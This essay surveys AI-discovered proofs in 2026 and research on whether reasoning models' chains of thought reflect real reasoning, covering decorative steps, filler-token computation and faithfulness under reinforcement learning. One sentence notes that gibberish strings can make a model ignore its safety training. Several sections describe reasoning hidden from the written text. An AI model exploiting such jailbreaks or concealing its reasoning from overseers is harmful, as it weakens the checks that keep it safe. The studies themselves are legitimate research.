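The second major result is in theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables, such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$". With $n$ variables, there are $2^n$ choices to try. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that cuts this to about $1.618^n$, which is much better but still exponential.

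In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that there is some constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least $2^{cn}$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Faster algorithms might be found, but their running time would still grow exponentially. Researchers used ETH to argue that many other algorithms were already about as fast as possible. For example, if ETH held, no method of finding $k$ people in a network who all know each other could do much better than trying every group of $k$.

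On October 26, 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes ETH. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as a polynomial factor multiplied by

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

Dividing the exponent by $n$ leaves $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, up to a constant. This falls toward zero as $n$ grows, so no fixed $c$ can work.

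The algorithm counts the solutions instead of searching for one. Counting is harder, but algebra offers indirect ways to recover a count. Shiva Kintali, who posted a simplified version within a day, lists four ingredients: sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement and rational interpolation. Sparsification replaces a formula with several simpler ones that have fewer conditions. Impagliazzo and Paturi developed it with Francis Zane around the time they proposed ETH. Bounding the occurrences limits how many conditions each variable appears in. Interpolation reconstructs a function from its values at a few points. Much of the toolkit was therefore already known, and the discovery was a combination that beat every exponential bound.

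Anthropic had reached the same conclusion independently. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's announcement, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper's page on Hexagon, its hosting site, describes the text as primarily AI-generated and lists human understanding as "some parts".

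Lean has checked both companies' proofs. A Lean check guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended result. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined OpenAI's formal statement and found that it does, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, so it has no practical advantage on any input that fits in a real computer. Fortnow notes that it also gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem.

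A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page refutation of ETH. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, although they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions. For a quarter of a century people had not known that ETH was false, but once they knew, they could find a short proof fairly quickly.

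### Other discoveries

In early October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on 372 open problems. One of them, with a version in Lean, gives a way to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices in about $n^{2.25}$ steps, compared with about $n^3$ for the method students learn. Fortnow cautioned in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that nobody had yet fully verified the collection. If the proofs held up, he wrote, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades.

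The most famous result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that their solutions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed at some point. The Next Web reports that the effort took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, or roughly a century of continuous work by one agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes a description of the underlying model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

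Credit for the result is disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one, and that OpenAI denies this. If the central method came from people, the agents showed great skill in execution but less originality. Because of this uncertainty, and because people directed the work, the unit distance disproof is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

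A different kind of test would use unpublished problems that experts have already solved. A system that predicts what experts would write should tend to repeat their plausible mistakes. If a model disagreed with the experts' answer and was right, imitation of experts would be a poor explanation for its answer. Even then, its method might not be new, since a well-known technique can solve an unpublished problem.

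### How much of this is search?

All these results come from fields where a program or an expert can check whether an answer is right. Reinforcement learning works best in such fields, and failures are also easiest to discard there. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that the AI behind OpenAI's October manuscripts solved under 10% of the problems it received. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who studied the unit distance proof, also warns that a published success leaves out all the times an AI wrongly claimed a proof.

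A success rate below 10% is extraordinary on famous open problems. Unlike on a multiple-choice test, guessing essentially never produces a valid proof, and most mathematicians never solve even one such problem. The failures still matter for the first sense of understanding, reliable performance, and the successes are not evidence about subjects where answers can't be dependably checked, such as the interpretation of a historical document.

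Perhaps the models simply try an enormous number of things. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist who contributed to the remarks on the unit distance proof, suggests a way to think about this. He measures the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits to write down and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

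$$2^k + t$$

because someone without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which is a single bit, though a very surprising one. Another would be to generalize Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third: use number systems of increasing size but keep the primes small. Gowers guesses that the whole series is fairly short, and shorter than the one for a celebrated human proof about distances by Larry Guth and Nets Katz.

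This measure also gives a limit on what blind search can achieve. Anthropic's model wrote 14 million tokens in reaching the ETH refutation. Even if every token had been a separate guess at the hints, that would cover only about 24 bits, since $2^{24}$ is about 17 million. A thousand runs of the same length would add only ten more bits. Two or three dozen yes-or-no hints are very far from a complete algorithm, so although large-scale search certainly helped, the model must have supplied the rest through something like an expert's knowledge of which steps are promising. The main disagreement is over whether that knowledge counts as understanding.

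Gowers first thought that the model had proved the unit distance conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that it had disproved it. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by luck, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. OpenAI's October release included a Lean-checked proof of the unique games conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to solve certain problems even approximately. Luck with counterexamples can't explain that result, though people will need time to judge how original the proof's ideas are.

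The models may also have recombined known techniques. Nobody involved denies that this is true of the unit distance proof, whose major ingredients were all already in the literature. Wood thinks the same experts would have found the counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one. Litt told Scientific American that the model got lucky in finding a case the experts had missed, but he suspected that such cases are not very rare. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, also in Scientific American, says that people spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so an easy solution can go unnoticed. Fortnow accepts that he failed to foresee AI finding proofs at all. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that he still believes P versus NP, the great open question of his field, needs new techniques that AI won't come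 up with on its own.

These points reasonably limit the claim of originality, but recombination at this level is hard to distinguish from understanding. The construction required seeing that a theorem about towers of number systems could answer a question about dots on a page, then choosing a region size, primes and a number system that made the calculation work. Tsimerman, who knew most of the pieces, calls the construction "intimidating" even for someone who knows how it ends.

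### Solving a problem and understanding it

Mathematicians want a proof to do more than settle a question. In his contribution to the remarks by Alon and colleagues, Thomas Bloom asks whether any given AI-generated proof has taught people something new about the problem. His answer for the disproof of the unit distance conjecture is a qualified yes. The disproof showed that number theory is far more relevant to such questions than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

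The answer to Bloom's question weakens the inference from solving a problem to understanding it, but doesn't directly settle whether a model understands, because the question is about what people understand. If a correct proof can bring experts only limited insight, then a model could be correct without having insight. Fortnow gives a human example in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof by Johan Håstad. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, Fortnow "had nothing". He felt he understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof.

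Fortnow, however, was checking someone else's proof, which requires only confirming that each step follows from the ones before. Finding a proof means choosing among a vast number of valid steps, nearly all of which lead nowhere. It is hard to see how anyone could choose well without some grasp of the problem, and this is the best reason to take the discoveries as evidence of understanding.

Much human discovery would fail the stricter tests that people now apply to AI, under which a combination of known methods, a lucky choice of problem or a long series of failures rules out understanding. Litt compares the unit distance proof to two admired human results, Zeev Dvir's solution of the finite field Kakeya problem and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Both are fairly short, clever arguments that settled well-known problems, and nobody concludes from their brevity that Dvir and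 Huang didn't understand them. Mathematicians also search in parallel, fail most of the time, and publish mainly their successes.

When a person proves a hard theorem, colleagues can safely assume that the person has related abilities, such as explaining the proof, adapting it to a similar question and solving easier problems in the same area. Long experience with mathematicians supports this assumption. Researchers have no comparable experience with reasoning models, some of which have solved hard problems while failing easy ones.

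Wood also points out that the unit distance proof used ideas close to earlier work that the model did not cite. If a person had written the proof, colleagues would assume that the author didn't know that work and had rediscovered the ideas. But a language model is, in Wood's words, "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work", so readers can't tell from the proof which ideas the model worked out and which it remembered.

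## The case that the models retrieve learned patterns

If readers can't tell from a proof which ideas a model worked out and which it remembered, memory may account for more of the result than it seems to. Subbarao Kambhampati thinks memory does account for more. He accepts what the models have achieved, and when Quanta Magazine asked him about the unit distance problem, he said, "We are in wondrous times." But he disputes the usual explanation, that the models reason their way to an answer in the text they write beforehand.

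### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati hypothesizes that a reasoning model, like the base model it came from, works by approximate retrieval, stitching together loosely matching patterns from its training. Training has turned the text into numerical patterns in which similar pieces of writing lie close together. The model draws on these patterns instead of looking up stored documents, and it can blend pieces that no author ever put side by side.

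On this account the chain of thought helps because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Kambhampati compares it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory: the words hardly matter as long as they shake something useful loose, though related words may help. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, treat the chain of thought as an addition $A$ to the task $T$ that raises the chance of a correct answer:

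$$P(\text{correct answer} \mid T + A) > P(\text{correct answer} \mid T)$$

Training teaches the model to produce a suitable $A$ for each task. The inequality doesn't require $A$ to make sense to a reader. For example, adding some strings of gibberish to a request can get a model to ignore its safety training.

The hypothesis also explains why the models have improved most in mathematics and programming. A grader can check answers in those fields, so training can supply an enormous number of verified examples of successful steps. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the process as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". The grader tests the model's guesses, and training on the results improves them. In their example, a model trained to multiply numbers of a certain length soon guesses badly on longer ones, so the training has to be repeated at each new length. Kambhampati thinks the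 models usually don't learn the underlying algorithm. They can follow steps only up to some limit, which more training raises, and he believes the models reached that limit in Apple's puzzle study, *Illusion of Thinking*.

Melanie Mitchell's claims about written reasoning are more cautious. She says that models answer more accurately when they produce it, that the text does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and that much of it is useless, so that "you can actually take it out". Someone could accept all three claims and still believe that the models reason. Most of the experiments test Mitchell's claims directly and Kambhampati's hypothesis only indirectly.

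### Models trained on the wrong working

A chain of thought in ordinary language is hard to check for validity, because it can run to dozens of pages and a sentence can have several reasonable interpretations. Kambhampati's group therefore chose a task in which a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The models started from random parameters and were trained on no human text.

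Each training example contained a maze, the record of a search through it, and the resulting path. The search used A\*, a standard algorithm that keeps a list of cells it could visit next and always chooses the cell $n$ with the lowest

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. Every entry in the record either adds a cell to the list or marks one as visited. A program can replay the entries and catch any that break the rules.

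The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes with the records shuffled, so that each maze came with the search record of an unrelated maze, followed by the correct path for the original maze. They also trained a model on paths alone. Each model had about 380 million parameters and learned from 500,000 examples. The researchers then further trained the models that wrote records with GRPO, rewarding correct paths. The table gives the percentage of new mazes each model solved, first on the kind of maze it had trained on and then on cave-like mazes from a different generator.

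| Training mazes | Search records | Same kind | Same kind, after GRPO | Caves | Caves, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching, no loops | None | 10.0 | – | 0.1 | – |
| Branching, no loops | Correct | 79.9 | 89.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Branching, no loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 99.5 | 11.7 | 14.4 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 89.1 | 62.1 | 91.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 98.5 | 95.4 | 99.2 |

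The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were solving, yet they did better than the models trained on correct records. When the researchers swapped only some of the records, accuracy dropped, then recovered as the share of swapped records approached 100%. It seems to have mattered more that the records followed a consistent pattern than that they were meaningful. The researchers found largely the same thing when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, which had already learned from ordinary text.

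Reinforcement learning didn't make the records more meaningful either. In the random-wall model trained on correct records, GRPO raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the corresponding model for branching mazes, validity stayed at 97% to 98%. Rewarding correct answers should favor whatever helps produce them, so valid search steps can't have been the main source of the random-wall model's improvement.

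Valmeekam and colleagues also emphasize the correct paths that followed invalid records, but this evidence is weaker because one illegal entry makes a whole record invalid. If a record has 500 entries and the model gets each one right 99.96% of the time, only $0.9996^{500}$, or about 82%, of its records will be valid. The random-wall model's rate before GRPO was close to this, so it could have been following the algorithm almost perfectly, with occasional errors. The branching-maze results also pose a problem for Kambhampati's view that describing one's reasoning is much harder for a language model than guessing the solution. The model solved 10% of the mazes when trained on paths alone and 80% when trained to write out the search first, and 97.7% of the solutions in the second case came with an error-free record.

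The swapped records are much stronger evidence that intermediate text can help without meaning anything. But they don't fit well with the comparison to jogging one's memory, because a record of a different maze gives no clue to the right path. The model has to find the path internally, from the maze itself. It can't have memorized the answers, because the generator can produce more than $10^{100}$ different branching mazes.

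It is less clear why the records help at all. They may let the network do more computation before it has to commit to a path. Or learning to predict them may teach the model how the grid works, since even the wrong record shows which cells are neighbors. Testing a trained model without letting it write a record would help separate these explanations.

The experiment also differs from the training of a model like R1-Zero. The maze models learned to imitate records that the researchers supplied, whereas R1-Zero wrote its own text and training reinforced what led to correct answers. So R1-Zero's text could be meaningful even though the maze models' text was not. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this. They hold that intermediate text doesn't have to mean anything, and that any meaning people find in it may be a coincidence.

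### Dots in place of reasoning

Before the first reasoning models appeared, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) had already removed the words altogether. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, they trained a small model to search a list of numbers for three that add up to zero, adding each digit position separately and ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers work because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0.

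With lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a model that had to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, close to guessing, while a model that first produced a row of dots was right 100% of the time. Although the dots are identical, the network does a separate calculation at each one. It can add a different pair of numbers at each dot and then check whether any number in the list completes the sum. To test this, the researchers retrained only the network's last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy was 98% with about 60% of the dots and fell as they removed more, so the calculations at the dots contributed to the answer.

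To learn this trick, the model needed examples with the sums of the pairs written out in place of the dots. These made up half of its training examples. Without them, it reached about 71%, no better than a model that answered immediately. Examples in which each step depended on the one before didn't help. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from dots on ordinary questions.

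More recent models do gain from filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) shows that frontier-scale models carry out several steps of reasoning over dots or a meaningless count up from one. Its method recovers the intermediate values from the network's activations (the numbers it computes at each position), and the experiments show that these positions causally carry information about the task.

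Dots can't replace written steps on every problem, which limits how far a chain of thought can be a mere prompt to memory. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of successive operations for each token. More dots allow more calculations side by side, but not a longer sequence of them, because a dot is the same whatever the network has just worked out. A written word or number can depend on that result, and the network can use it at the next token. To track several cups through hundreds of swaps, for example, a model can write down their order after each swap and continue from there. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no practical number of dots would let a network of fixed depth solve such problems at every length. When a problem needs a long series of dependent steps, the text therefore has to carry information from one step to the next, even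 if people can't read it.

### How much of the text a model uses

The maze and dot models were small and specially trained. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, a study from Northeastern University and Berkeley since extended to newer models, examined the chains of thought that open reasoning models write on ordinary mathematics problems. The researchers slightly changed the numbers in one step, stopped the model there, and made it answer at once. They then compared its confidence in its original final answer with and without the change. Their score for a step $s$ is

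$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y \mid C, s) - P(y \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y \mid C', s) - P(y \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

where $y$ is the answer the model gave after its full chain of thought, $C$ is the text before the step, and $s'$ and $C'$ are versions with altered numbers. The first difference is large if the model needs the step even when everything before it is intact. The second is large if a correct step can rescue the model from earlier errors.

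A step counted as decorative if its score was at most 0.005, meaning that changing it moved the model's confidence by half a percentage point or less on average. On the MATH problems, nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks of earlier work. A model could correct an error in a check and then give a wrong answer based on that same error. The researchers got the model to use the check in up to 51% of these cases by altering its activations while it processed the check. The text of the check stayed the same, so its presence alone doesn't show that the model is using it. This is a good reason to be cautious about R1-Zero's "aha moment".

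But the percentages probably overstate how much of the text is useless. Suppose the third step of a twenty-step solution finds that one side of a triangle is 12. If the researchers stop the model there, it hasn't yet worked out the final answer, whether the step gives 12 or 13, so the step scores about zero even if all the later steps depend on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some causal pathways. They also found that later steps tend to score higher, as one would expect if the method scores early steps too low.

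They also deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy barely fell, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This test has a similar weakness, because the remaining steps may contain results that the model derived using the deleted ones.

Retraining avoids that problem, since the model then has to write the shorter version itself. After fine-tuning on 300 shortened examples, Nemotron3-Nano-30B still solved 88% of the test problems from MATH, and its average chain of thought fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 66%, but that is roughly the share that remained.) On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% with a fifth fewer tokens. Mitchell is right that one can remove a lot of the text, but the model may still need the rest.

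### Whether reinforcement learning makes the text matter

Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models a reason to write faithful chains of thought. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by measuring the same models before and after RLVR. They cut off each chain of thought after every token, made the model answer early, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of its eventual answer after $k$ tokens. The causal importance of a chain of $T$ tokens is

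$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model that has settled on its answer before it starts writing scores zero. A model that can't tell what the answer will be until near the end scores high.

They also tested whether the text was sufficient. They removed any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning, then had a second model, GPT-4o mini, try to work out the answer twice, first from the reasoning alone and then with the question in view. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both answers matched.

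The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that could already follow instructions, on 40 kinds of puzzles and problems. During RLVR, causal importance fell on 19 of these tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On one of these 18, which involved rotating and cropping a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points.

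Yu and colleagues then trained the model again on the same tasks without letting it reason in writing. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, answering directly worked about 5 points better on average. On the other tasks, the model did 18 points better when it wrote out its reasoning. So the model ignored its chain of thought mainly on tasks where it didn't need one. This is evidence against the idea that the text is always a transcript of the reasoning, and also against the idea that it never plays a part in producing the answer.

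On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, the text became much more important when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on a few explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini. Without explanations, causal importance ended at about 0.05 and accuracy at about 30%. With 64 or more, causal importance rose to about 0.4, and accuracy finished well above the original level. Unlike in the mazes, sensible working was useful here, although the researchers would have to test swapped explanations to be sure that the sense was what helped. Rewarding both measures directly during RLVR also raised them, with no loss of accuracy. Meaningless reasoning is therefore avoidable in this kind of training, but rewarding only the answer does nothing to prevent it.

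### Recovering from a corrupted chain of thought

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that reasoning models usually don't build on mistakes inserted into their chains of thought, as a model that only continued its text in a plausible way might be expected to do. They took correct chains of thought from nine open models and altered them at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They inserted a wrong step, an invented fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of a chain of thought about something else. Each model then continued its own altered chain eight times, and it passed if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

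Most models passed nearly every time in mathematics, science and logic. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The strongest kept more than 99% accuracy even when the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps in a row.

One problem asks for a two-digit number $N$ such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times $N$. So $500 + N = 9N - 12$, and $N$ is 64. The researchers inserted the false statement that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model rejected the statement and went back to the equation. When they instead inserted a correct step from another model, the model being tested wrote "Wait", checked the step and accepted it. An unfamiliar style may have been enough to trigger the check, but the model still had to tell a correct step from a false one.

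This is the best evidence in these experiments that the models process the content of what they write. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and a model that can easily find the answer again has little need of the damaged text. The researchers also had models continue each other's chains from 30% of the way through, and the results depended far more on which model continued the chain than on which had started it. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest, solved 97.1% of the problems when continuing the weakest model's chains and 99.3% when continuing its own. The weakest model solved 67.1% when continuing QwQ-32B's chains and 65.3% when continuing its own.

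The most harmful change overall was having another model paraphrase the chain of thought, even though the paraphrase kept its meaning. This lowered accuracy more consistently than false statements or random characters did. The paraphrases had removed most of the expressions of doubt, which normally appear in about 15% of sentences. The models continued in the more confident style, and several wrote much shorter chains. Kambhampati's hypothesis explains this well, since it holds that the style of the text affects which continuation the model retrieves. But a person who stopped checking their work would also make more mistakes. On the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after an unrelated passage near the start raised the pass rate by 20.5 points. The word could be a cue that retrieves a familiar kind of text, or it could prompt the model to do a real check, and this experiment doesn't show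 which.

### Reasoning that never appears in the text

There is strong evidence that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable account of how it reaches its answer, but the model may still be reasoning. The calculation may take place in the network's activations, as it did when the model in the dot experiment found three numbers that add up to zero. People can also solve a problem correctly and then give a poor account of how they did it.

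Newer models may be better at such hidden reasoning. Pfau and colleagues noted that GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from dots, whereas more recent models do, although the tests used different problems. A supporter of the retrieval view could reply that a model that answers without written working has only got better at guessing. Whether the hidden process is retrieval or reasoning depends on what the network computes before it answers. *Reading Between the Dots* recovered intermediate values, which suggest reasoning, at least on the problems it covers, because merely recalling an answer would not require them.

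Outsiders can't run most of these experiments on the leading commercial models, or check how faithful those models' reasoning is, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold the raw chains of thought, according to Quanta Magazine. Researchers therefore rely on models with public parameters, many of them small. The researchers who spoke to the magazine agreed that failures in such models may not carry over to the newest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI is much more dismissive of the critical papers and says the problem Apple found came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete.

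### What the retrieval view predicts

Only the retrieval view predicts that a model will do better on a problem that closely resembles many training examples than on a less familiar one that needs the same method and the same number of steps. If the model has understood the method, it should do about equally well on both. The selection view holds that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model choose well among abilities it already had. It is compatible with either result, because it concerns where an ability came from and not how it works.

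Length offers a way to test this. A model that follows a general method but sometimes slips should lose accuracy gradually as problems get longer. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one maze model only on correct search records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, and it solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range. If the chance of a slip is the same at every token, and the middle of the range (2,250 tokens) is typical, accuracy on a record of $L$ tokens should be about

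$$0.678^{\,L/2250}$$

| Length of the search record | Expected from a constant rate of slips | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | at least 84% | 72.8% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 tokens | about 52% | 35.0% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 tokens | about 48% | 16.2% |

The model did worse than expected on longer mazes and also on shorter ones, which should have been easier. The retrieval view predicts this, since both are unlike the training examples. The model may have struggled with longer mazes simply because it had never had to write that far into a record, but that can't explain the shortfall on shorter ones. For this small model, the evidence favors learned patterns over a general method, even though its training examples showed every step of a general method.

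The hypothesis is harder to test on large models, mainly because it doesn't define "approximate". Its defenders can always say that a model solved an unfamiliar problem by finding a looser match, or failed because no match was close enough. Even the unit distance proof can count as retrieval if retrieval includes combining known theorems in a new way. To make a testable prediction, researchers would have to define how similar two problems are, measure the distance from a new problem to the nearest training examples, and say in advance how accurate the model should be. They can do that when the training data are public, but the data for the models that have solved famous open problems are not.

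## The case that reinforcement learning selects abilities the base model already had

The selection view holds that a base model gets whatever understanding it has from predicting text. On this view, reinforcement learning teaches the model little more about mathematics or programming, and mainly makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. This is compatible with Kambhampati's hypothesis.

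The training method makes the idea plausible, because a model can't earn a reward for a solution it never writes. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) also points out that fine-tuning a model to imitate its own correct attempts, a much cruder method, can sometimes compete with reinforcement learning.

### Success over many attempts

Researchers test the selection view by giving a base model many attempts at each problem. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

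$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but the probability that it succeeds at least once in 128 attempts is $1-0.98^{128}$, or about 92%. A test's pass@k score is the average, over its problems, of the probability that the model succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts. With $k=1$ this is ordinary accuracy, and with a large $k$ it shows what share of the problems the model can solve at all.

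Training can raise one score and lower the other. Suppose a test has only two problems, and training changes a model's chances as follows.

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 56% |

The trained model is far more accurate, but it has nearly lost the ability to solve problem B.

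A language model gives every possible token a nonzero probability, so with enough attempts it would write any solution. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that what a model "can" solve therefore depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, there is 95% confidence that its chance of success per attempt is below about 1 in 2,700, but the chance may not be zero.

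### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. Most were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tests included six sets of mathematics problems, along with programming tasks and questions about images, and the models had up to 1,024 attempts at the harder problems.

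The trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

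Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and followed its progress. The table gives percentages for those problems and for 821 new ones from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
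| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Nearly all the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell only slightly. After that, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones, and pass@256 on the new ones fell by more than 4 points. The later training therefore seems to have fitted the model to the training problems. Five other training algorithms gave similar results to GRPO.

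Pass@k does show an expansion after distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce solutions written by a stronger one, so the lack of expansion after reinforcement learning isn't just a flaw in the metric. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a small Qwen model, the new model stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts both had. Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same problems in two ways. At 256 attempts, the model trained by supervised fine-tuning solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six tests, whereas the one trained by reinforcement learning solved fewer on four of them.

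Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim as well, that every line of reasoning in the trained models already existed in the base models. To support it, they had both versions of a model write 16 solutions to each of two AIME problems. They then calculated the base model's perplexity on each solution:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $x$ is the problem and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the solution. A low value means that the base model gives the tokens a high probability on average. The trained model's solutions scored about as low as the most typical of the base model's own.

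This test covers only two problems, and it can miss rare but decisive tokens. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives 990 of them a probability of 90% and the ten decisive ones a probability of 1%. The perplexity is 1.16, only slightly higher than the 1.11 it would be if every token had a probability of 90%. But the base model would choose all ten decisive tokens only once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

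### Right answers from wrong working

With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would have about a 64% chance ($1-0.999^{1024}$) of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved, those with an accuracy below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing doesn't seem to explain most of the base model's successes, though the samples are small.

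One solution that the paper presents as correct shows how difficult such checks are. The problem is to find how many of 900 residents own all four of the items listed. The base model first gets a negative number, rejects it as impossible and starts again. It eventually sets up the right equation, but adds 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 + 2 × 234 to get 805 instead of 905. Both totals are too low by 100, so the errors cancel when it subtracts, and it gets the correct answer, 73. The solution is good evidence that a base model can detect a mistake and try again without any reinforcement learning, although a strict grader would reject it for the arithmetic errors.

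In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard on a large scale, counting an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the working were correct. They had another reasoning model check the working several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with RLVR. The base model caught up when only the answer counted, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts, when the working counted too. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training text ended, so the model can't have remembered their answers.

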